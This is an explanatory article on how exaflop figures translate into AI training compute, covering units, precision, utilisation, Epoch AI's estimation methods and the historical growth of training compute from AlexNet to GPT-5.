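# Exaflop-scale computing targets for training AI models, and what they imply

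## What exaflops measure and how they become a training budget

An exaflop machine is a computer that can carry out a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. Supercomputing centres first used the term for machines that simulate weather, materials and nuclear weapons. Companies and governments have since adopted it for clusters of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. They announce the capacity of those clusters in exaflops, zettaflops (thousands of exaflops), gigawatts of electric power or numbers of chips.

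Outsiders read such announcements for clues about future models, because the amount of arithmetic used in training has grown along with what models can do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times per year since 2020. Estimating what model an announced machine could train takes several steps of arithmetic, and a careless choice of unit at the start can make the answer wrong by a factor of hundreds.

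A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the training software adjusts it according to a score. Inference is running the trained model to answer users or do work. All three can run on the same chips, so a cluster's size alone does not show how much of it is used for training.

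### Totals and speeds

Computers store most of the numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a few digits and an exponent. One addition or multiplication of two of these numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produced a model. A common outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is 2.1×10^25 FLOP. A machine's capacity is a speed, measured in FLOP per second.

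"Flops" can mean either a total number of floating-point operations or the number performed per second, because the final "s" sometimes marks a plural and sometimes abbreviates "per second". The two quantities differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. A reader who sees "10^25 flops" in an article about a model and "16 zettaflops" in a press release from Oracle, the cloud company, may well compare them directly, although the first is a total and the second is a speed. The FLOP thresholds in some AI laws are also totals. The unambiguous spelling for the speed is exaFLOP/s.

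The total computation a machine performs is its sustained speed multiplied by its running time. A machine that sustained 1 exaFLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) would perform 8.64×10^22 FLOP. No real machine sustains its advertised speed on a training run, and the advertised speed depends on the number format the chip uses.

### Precision and sparsity

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip processes more of them per second.

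Each of NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips contains many identical compute blocks. According to NVIDIA's slides for the Hot Chips conference (NVIDIA, 2024), one block performs 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle at 16 bits, 8,192 at 8 bits or 16,384 at 4 bits. Each step counts as two FLOP, so the chip's peak speed is twice the number of steps per cycle, multiplied by the number of blocks and the clock rate.

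Sparsity doubles the quoted peak speed again. If half the weights in each small group are zeros, the chip can skip them, and the manufacturer counts the skipped work as if the chip had done it. Dense speed is the peak without skipping zeros. Developers usually train large models dense, because the weights keep changing during training and do not settle into the required pattern of zeros by themselves. The sparse figure is therefore of little use for estimating a training run, though it is often the largest number on the specification sheet.

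The table gives the peak speeds of a single Blackwell GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work). NVIDIA's published figures are for the GB200 Superchip, which holds two of these GPUs, so they are halved here. For 16 and 8 bits, NVIDIA publishes only the sparse speed, and the dense speed in the table is half the per-GPU sparse speed.

| Precision | Dense peak, petaFLOP/s | Sparse peak, petaFLOP/s |
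|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.04 | none listed |
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8-bit | 5 | 10 |
| 4-bit | 10 | 20 |

A petaFLOP/s is a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s. The fastest entry is 500 times the slowest, and both are for the same chip. Versions of the chip also differ slightly. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists a dense 16-bit peak of 2.25 petaFLOP/s for the B200, a version with a 1,000-watt limit.

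An exaflop on the TOP500 list and an "AI exaflop" are different units. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations at 64 bits. Scientific simulations need this precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a neural network tolerates much more rounding error, so developers do most of its multiplications at 16 or 8 bits while keeping some running sums at higher precision. An AI exaflop is usually a theoretical peak at one of these lower precisions, sometimes with sparsity included.

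NVIDIA describes its GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs, as "an exascale computer in a single rack". That is true at 4 bits with sparsity, where the rack peaks at 1,440 petaFLOP/s. At 64 bits, the precision the TOP500 uses, it peaks at 2.88 petaFLOP/s, so reaching 1 exaFLOP/s would take about 350 racks. The gap between 64-bit and lower-precision speeds is also widening. According to AnandTech, a B200 does 40 teraFLOP/s (0.04 petaFLOP/s) at 64 bits, down from 67 teraFLOP/s for its predecessor, the H100, but is more than twice as fast at 16 bits.

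Comparisons between chip generations can mix precisions in the same way. NVIDIA puts the dense 4-bit peak of Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the chip, at 15 petaFLOP/s and calls this a 7.5-fold increase over the H100. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, and the ratio matches only its 8-bit peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s, so a good part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers. Whether a developer can use that part of the gain depends on the job. NVIDIA reports that in inference, its 4-bit format often loses less than about 1% of accuracy compared with 8 bits. Its conference slides also list difficulties with low precision, including a narrow range of representable values and rounding noise.

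### Counting the operations in a model

There are two standard ways to work out training compute. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter multiplies an incoming value, and the product is added to a running sum. These two operations make 2 FLOP, the count that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also uses for inference. In training, the software then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass involves two calculations of the same size as the first, one to pass the error signal to the previous layer and one to find how far to adjust the parameter. They add 4 FLOP, for 6 in all.

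A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, thus takes about 6 × 10^11 × 5×10^12 = 3×10^24 FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the tokens before it. By Epoch AI's count, attention operations per token rise in proportion to the length of the context, the text the model processes at once. For a large model, the omission is usually minor with a few thousand tokens of context, but not with hundreds of thousands.

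Two developments in model design and training have made the rule easier to misuse. The first is the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of parameters (the "experts") and routes each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore use the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the total would overstate training compute twentyfold. A mixture-of-experts model still tends to demand more of the machine than its FLOP count suggests, because the chips have to hold all the parameters in memory and uneven traffic among the experts can leave some chips idle.

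RL breaks the rule in another way. The model first generates attempts at a task, and this inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The developer then trains on some or all of the attempts at the usual 6. Suppose the model generates ten attempts of equal length at each task and the developer trains on one. For each token in that one attempt, generation takes 20 FLOP per active parameter and training takes 6, for a total of 26 instead of 6. Some methods also run a second model to score the attempts, which adds more. An outsider therefore cannot calculate the compute of an RL stage from the model's size and training data without knowing how many attempts the developer generated and discarded.

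RL also makes an older way of estimating token counts less reliable. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a fixed compute budget, pretraining worked best at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, now called the Chinchilla ratio after their model. Many estimators used it to guess a token count from a parameter count. In *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture on Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, suggested that because of RL, models may train on 100 times more data than the ratio implies. RL and inference both run the model constantly, and a smaller model takes less compute each time it runs. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the difference is between 2 trillion tokens and 200 trillion, so the budget could be 1.2×10^24 FLOP or 1.2×10^26. Pope inferred his figure from public information, and it may be some way off for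 any particular model, but it is still a good reason not to estimate a training budget from a parameter count alone.

### Counting the operations in a machine

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives the most operations the cluster could do in a second, and multiplying by the number of seconds gives the most it could do in the whole run. Utilisation is the share of that peak that becomes useful training operations. It usually counts only the operations in the first formula, so it excludes calculations that the software repeats to save memory, even though they keep the chips busy. With that definition, both formulas give the same quantity, the first from the operations training needs and the second from the hardware and its running time. An estimator who knows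 all but one of the inputs can solve for the missing one.

Well-tuned large workloads often reach 35 to 50% of peak, and poorly tuned ones can fall to 10 or 20%. They fall short because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and even a large matrix multiplication seldom runs at a chip's full rated speed. The percentage also depends on the precision at which the peak is measured. A chip that does 1 petaFLOP/s of useful work is at 40% of a 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s, but at 10% of a 4-bit peak of 10 petaFLOP/s.

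Software has a large effect on utilisation. In the MLPerf Training benchmark, companies measure how long their systems take to train a given model to a fixed quality. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reported that, in that round, AMD had gained about 20% from better software on unchanged hardware, and NVIDIA between 20 and 85% depending on the model. An estimate that assumes constant utilisation over a cluster's life may therefore be too high or too low, even if the chip count is exact.

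Two other percentages are easily mistaken for utilisation. Google reported from the same benchmark that pretraining on its own Ironwood chips scaled up to 4,096 of them with 96% efficiency. This figure compares a large group of chips with a smaller one to show how little performance was lost by adding chips, so a cluster could reach 96% while running at a third of its peak. Google also trained a model by RL on coding tasks with 640 chips and reported that the training chips waited less than 3% of the time, because the system wrote new attempts while learning from earlier ones. This figure measures idle time, and chips that are always busy can still run well below their peak. Google reported both results from short tests of its own hardware (the RL run took 18 minutes), but the second suggests that RL need not leave a machine idle.

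### A GPT-4-sized run on one exaflop

A machine with a dense 16-bit peak of 1 exaFLOP/s and 40% utilisation does 4×10^17 useful operations per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 3.5×10^24 FLOP. By the first formula, this is enough to train an ordinary model of 100 billion parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens.

A run the size of GPT-4's, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, is six times larger and would take this machine about 608 days, or 694 days at 35% utilisation and 486 at 50%. To finish within 100 days, a developer would need a little over 6 exaFLOP/s. A machine with one exaFLOP/s of the kind that matters for training is therefore small by 2026 standards and slow even for training a 2023 model.

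All of this assumes a dense 16-bit exaflop. The next table varies only the meaning of "1 exaflop". It assumes throughout that the machine is made of Blackwell GPUs with the peaks given earlier, and that the run is GPT-4-sized, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation.

| Meaning of "1 exaflop" | GPUs needed | Dense 16-bit peak, exaFLOP/s | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 25,000 | 62.5 | 10 days |
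| 16-bit, dense | 400 | 1 | 608 days |
| 8-bit, dense | 200 | 0.5 | 3.3 years |
| 4-bit, sparse | 50 | 0.125 | 13 years |

NVIDIA's 72-GPU "exascale" rack falls between the last two rows and would need a little over nine years. Training at 8 bits would shorten these times, perhaps by a factor approaching two, but would not change their order. If an announcement gives a figure in exaflops without stating the precision or whether the figure is dense or sparse, such a run could take anywhere from about a week and a half to more than a decade.

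Older papers often give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a sustained 1 petaFLOP/s, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Despite the "per second" in its name, the unit measures a total amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. The GPT-4-sized run is about 243,000 petaflop/s-days. This figure counts useful work, so the machine in the example needs 608,000 petaflop/s-days of peak capacity to complete the run.

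Analysts now tend to describe capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026), a report on a database of chip sales, explains that the unit lets them add up hardware from different makers. By AnandTech's figures, an H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of 990 teraFLOP/s, so 1,000 of them provide about 1 exaFLOP/s. The GPT-4-sized run needs about 614,000 H100-days at 40% utilisation, or about 6,100 H100s for 100 days. An A100, from the previous generation, is worth 0.32 H100e at 16 bits, and each GPU in a GB200 is worth about 2.5.

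Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is a useful check on the conversion. Hardwareluxx lists 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips there (the GB300 carries Blackwell Ultra, whose 16-bit peak is about the same as Blackwell's). At 2.5 H100e each, these 550,000 chips make about 1.4 million H100e, close to the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's dashboard. That is about 1.4 zettaFLOP/s of dense 16-bit compute. The same data centre could also accurately be called a 7.7-zettaflop machine, based on the chips' dense 4-bit peaks.

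H100e figures also have a weakness, because the conversion rate depends on the precision. One GPU of a GB200 is worth 2.5 H100e at 16 or 8 bits and 0.6 at 64 bits. At 4 bits there is no true rate, because the H100 lacks the format. The unit also measures a fleet's peak performance with every chip working on one task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. The arithmetic above gives up to about 160 runs of 100 days each, so "dozens" is on the cautious side. No company would use its fleet like this, because the same chips run experiments and serve customers, and a developer that does devote most of its machines to training will probably want one much larger model.

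### Memory, links and failures

Peak FLOP/s measures only how fast the arithmetic circuits can run, but memory supplies their data at a limited rate. A GB200 rack can do 720 petaFLOP/s of dense 4-bit arithmetic, while its memory delivers 576 terabytes per second. The circuits therefore have to perform 1,250 operations for each byte that arrives, or they will be idle part of the time.

Pretraining can usually keep a chip's arithmetic units busy because it processes many tokens in parallel and reuses each weight it fetches many times, but inference often cannot. In its study of token supply, Epoch AI splits inference into two stages. In the first (prefill), the model reads the user's text all at once, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. In the second (decoding), the model writes the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited by memory bandwidth, because the chips must fetch the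 weights and stored data about the preceding text again for every new token. Kimi K2.6, for example, is an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Reading those weights once takes a GB200 rack nearly 0.9 milliseconds, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators spread that time across hundreds of users by serving them in the same pass.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs, could produce with this model. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens per second when each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. It fell to 500 million when the input grew to 128,000 tokens, a 40-fold difference with the same chips and the same peak speed. Epoch AI based these estimates on a simplified hardware model, fitted to 111 benchmark runs of a sister language model, Kimi K2.5.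 The fit implied that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth.

Training also needs enough memory to hold the weights and several working values for each one, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. A trillion-parameter model therefore occupies around 16 terabytes before it has processed any text. A GB200 rack holds 13.4 terabytes, so the developer has to spread the model over more than one rack, and the speed of the links between chips then matters too.

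Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis that shows how much the links between GPUs matter for inference. A B200 served the model DeepSeek R1 at 941 tokens per second in an ordinary server of 8 GPUs, and at 4,130 in a rack that joins 72 GPUs by fast links. Wing is a venture capital firm reporting the result second-hand, but a small measurement error would not explain a 4.4-fold difference.

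Reliability mostly affects long training runs. The chips in a run usually work in step, so one failure can stop all of them. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 25,000 would have a failure about every hour and three quarters. The software saves the model's state at intervals. After a failure, it restarts from the last copy and loses the work done since. Spare machines and frequent saving reduce this loss. The second formula accounts for the loss as either lower utilisation or fewer productive seconds, with no change to the cluster's peak speed.

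Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 because the gap between peak speed and useful output in inference had grown so wide. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication as well as by FLOP/s. The index, whose method the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in storage and about 1,000 new tokens to process. This is close to the worst case for a measure based on arithmetic, because nearly all the work is moving stored data.

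By this measure, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), though its peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to the record of chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold for agentic inference (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), but only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit speed. Most of the difference comes from the two Blackwell families, which by mid-2026 supplied 73% of the world's capacity for agentic inference and 50% of its peak speed.

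When Epoch AI tested the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The index does not account for the maturity of a chip's software, which can greatly affect performance. Wing reports that code changes alone raised the speed of AMD's MI355X on one model from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second between February and May 2026. The 4.6-fold figure is also not a rate that can be extrapolated to future chips. In Li's model, the gain per GPU is eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin.

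For pretraining, dense FLOP/s at the right precision is still the better guide, since arithmetic is usually the main limit. RL's learning step resembles pretraining, but the attempts it learns from are generated by long stretches of decoding, where memory and interconnect limit speed. The more of a developer's training goes into RL, the less accurate a budget based on peak FLOP/s and a pretraining utilisation of 40% is likely to be.

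## Estimates of past training runs reconstructed from public details

Epoch AI estimated the usual figure for GPT-4's training compute, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, from second-hand reports about which chips OpenAI used and how long it ran them. Most figures for recent commercial models are also outside estimates, because developers seldom publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Epoch AI collects these estimates in a public database, which has training-compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%). Only 63 models have a figure for utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that went to useful computation, so anyone estimating compute from the hardware usually has to assume a value.

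The database records the run that produced the model, including the pretraining of any base model it was built on, and leaves out experiments and failed attempts. It counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so two runs with equal totals may have needed quite different amounts of machine time.

### Counting operations and counting chip-hours

When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and its data, which avoids guessing at utilisation. *Estimation*, the manual for its database, works through the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A forward pass takes about 3.1×10^8 FLOP per token, summed over the layers, and training takes three times as much. The paper reports 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is about 7.0×10^18 FLOP. OpenAI had earlier estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days,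 or 7.7×10^18 FLOP, for the same model.

If the developer reports only its hardware, Epoch uses the hardware formula and assumes a utilisation, typically 30 to 50% for a large run. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had trained its image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an NVIDIA chip two generations older than the H100). Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

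A few developers publish enough detail to estimate training compute from both hardware use and operation counts, so the two results can be compared. Meta reported 1.72 million A100-hours for Llama 2 70B, which at 40% utilisation comes to 7.7×10^23 FLOP. Its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4×10^23, about 9% more. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", shows both calculations for five older systems, with results that differ by 6% to about 50%. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the operation count is 4.7×10^17 FLOP, and the hardware estimate, based on two gaming GPUs running for five to six days, is 5.0×10^17.

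The estimate for GPT-4 is based only on hardware. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Over 95 days, this gives 2.1×10^25 FLOP at one-third utilisation and 2.6×10^25 at 40%. The estimate depends far more on whether the leak is accurate than on which of these utilisation rates is used.

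### Working back from costs and test scores

Sometimes the training cost is the only public detail from which to estimate compute. For the model Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by the rental price of a GPU at Scaleway, a cloud provider, and converted the resulting GPU-hours into 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's comments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch converted this into a range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4×10^25, near the geometric mean.

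An H100 running at 40% of its dense 16-bit peak does about 1.4×10^18 useful FLOP in an hour. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. A ninefold range is reasonable because a developer that owns its chips may pay less per hour, and people who mention a training cost rarely say whether it covers only the final run.

For models with no usable details, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's score, and takes the median estimate over all available benchmarks. Newer models score higher with the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of an efficient new one. Epoch therefore fits the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's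 Llama 3 family.

Epoch tested the method by leaving out models of known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were too high. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient Chinese model, whose estimate was 4.6 times too high. The largest model in the test used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so Epoch could not check the curve above that level.

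Estimating training compute from benchmark scores fails for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Part of their score comes from this extra inference, so the usual relation between score and training compute does not hold. Epoch believes both models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP but gives no number for either. It also warns against using compute figures derived from benchmarks as evidence that compute raises benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

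### The landmark runs and their margins of error

Epoch gives each record a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The manual uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label puts GPT-4's compute between 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP, although the lower end would be barely twice GPT-3's compute. The labels are coarse, so a particular estimate can be more precise than its label suggests.

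A separate Epoch list of models above 10^25 FLOP describes estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The table uses whichever label is available.

| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5×10^17 | Operations and chip-hours | Factor of 2 to 3 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | About 1.5×10^23 | 300,000 times AlexNet, by OpenAI's count | Factor of 2 to 3 |
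| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10^23 | Published parameters and data | Confident, by Epoch's rules |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Reported chips and duration | Speculative in the manual, low-precision in the list |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | Benchmarks and some hardware details | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Published parameters and data | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Benchmarks | Low-precision |
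| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Training time, available chips and xAI's statements | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Comparison with related models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5×10^26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 | No label, "significant uncertainty" |

The top of the table depends heavily on xAI. The estimate for Grok 3 rests partly on statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from the details of Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled it up, using public statements it calls "often vague". It estimated 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for 102 days, at a cost of about $490 million. Dividing 5×10^26 FLOP by those hours gives an average of about 565 teraFLOP/s per chip. That would be 57% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak, which is above the normal range, or a little under 30% of its 8-bit peak. The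 FLOP and chip-hour estimates are most consistent if xAI did much of the work at 8 bits, or if one of them is somewhat off.

Small errors in these totals also make it hard to tell how xAI divided its compute between pretraining and RL. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) reports that the company said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If both models used the same amount of compute for pretraining, the totals in the table imply that RL made up only about 9% of Grok 4's compute. That share rises to 44% if Grok 3's true total was 3×10^26, which is well within a factor of 3 of the estimate.

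### From a 3.4-month doubling to five times a year

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's 2018 analysis for OpenAI was the first widely read attempt to fit a trend to such figures. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. They thought the trend could continue for several more years but noted that cost would eventually limit it. The hardware for the largest runs then cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. At tenfold annual growth and constant prices, the cost of a $5 million run would reach $1 trillion in little more than five years. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) soon questioned how long experiments could keep growing this fast.

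Growth in training compute stalled long before money ran out. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind announced in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two systems.

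Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, they restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for the period it covered, but compute grew unusually fast during that period.

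The researchers preferred the explanation that there were two parallel trends. From late 2015, a few companies began to fund projects about a hundred times larger than ordinary research models, including AlphaGo. In an analysis that ended in 2017 or 2018, these projects came at the end of the data, so the jump in size looked like faster growth. Among the large projects alone, compute doubled only about every ten months up to 2022. But the evidence for two trends is not very strong. The researchers first picked the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they also considered a single trend that slowed after 2017.

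By 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models and no longer divided them into two trends. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by compute when they were released. Their compute had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010, but by only 4.2 a year since about 2018. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two very large runs near the start of the later period, flattened the trend line and lowered that rate to 3.3. Epoch summarized the growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

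The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, which Epoch attributes to their starting small and catching up with the largest game-playing and vision systems. After mid-2020, when they had caught up, compute for the leading language models grew about fivefold a year. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9-fold a year, but it is based on only five models and has a 90% interval of 4 to 63.

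Epoch also checked whether its growth rate would have predicted the compute of the largest models of 2023 from GPT-3. Growth of four times a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and five times a year gives 3×10^25, which bracket the estimate of 2×10^25. The test is partly circular because Epoch had used the same models to estimate the rate. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the frontier. Extrapolating those rates to March 2023 gives a range of about 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 FLOP, which includes the GPT-4 estimate but would have been a much less useful forecast.

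The table converts the main measurements to both forms.

| Source | Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestones, 2010 to 2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale only, 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, about 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
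| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI estimates the current growth rate at five times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch now counts only the top five models as the frontier, but the cut-off makes little difference. When its 2024 study varied the cut-off between 5 and 20 models, the growth rate since 2010 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

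The choice of starting point matters more. Epoch's dashboard shows growth of about 10,000-fold among the top five language models since 2020, but the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was only about 1,700-fold, or 4.3 times a year. GPT-3 was far larger than the other language models of early 2020, so a line through the top five starts much lower than one drawn from GPT-3.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) attributes to Epoch a much higher rate of growth in training compute, 44 times a year since 2023. This contradicts Epoch's own pages and is impossible with the existing supply of chips. Three years at that rate would take the largest training run from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP to about 1.8×10^30. The world's AI chips, which Epoch counted as equivalent to 15 million H100s, would need nearly ten years to do that much work at 40% utilisation. The number may be a misprint for 4.4, the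 annual growth factor since 2010 in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them longer or using faster ones. The increase from AlexNet to GPT-4 came from all three. AlexNet's developers used two GPUs and OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 for GPT-4, or 12,500 times as many. GPT-4's training run was about 17 times as long, and each chip had nearly 200 times the peak speed. The product of these factors is about 43 million, which matches the ratio of the two compute estimates.

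Epoch AI fitted the same split to frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, larger clusters account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, below the measured 4.2, because some models have a recorded chip count but no recorded duration, or the reverse. For models with all the details recorded, the product is 4.3.

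Utilisation may also have improved, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out. Epoch credits lower precision with an eightfold improvement over ten years, so some of the growth in FLOP comes from less precise operations.

Longer runs are the least repeatable of these sources of growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to enlarge their clusters faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate, or use several clusters in one run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

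### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Another increase of that size would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP or more. But Epoch concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at GPT-5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the run and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2.1×10^26 FLOP, more than three times the 6.4×10^25 that Epoch inferred from benchmarks. The gap is within the benchmark method's error, but it affects any calculation of how much smaller GPT-5's training run was.

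GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. It was expensive to run, with prices 15 times those of OpenAI's GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output. The extra pretraining may still have worked. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from the eight text models of the Llama 3 family and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, or better.

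Meanwhile, OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less additional compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including RL. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the much larger amount used in pretraining.

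To illustrate the saving with round numbers, Epoch supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, at about a ninth of the total cost. The tenfold cut in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

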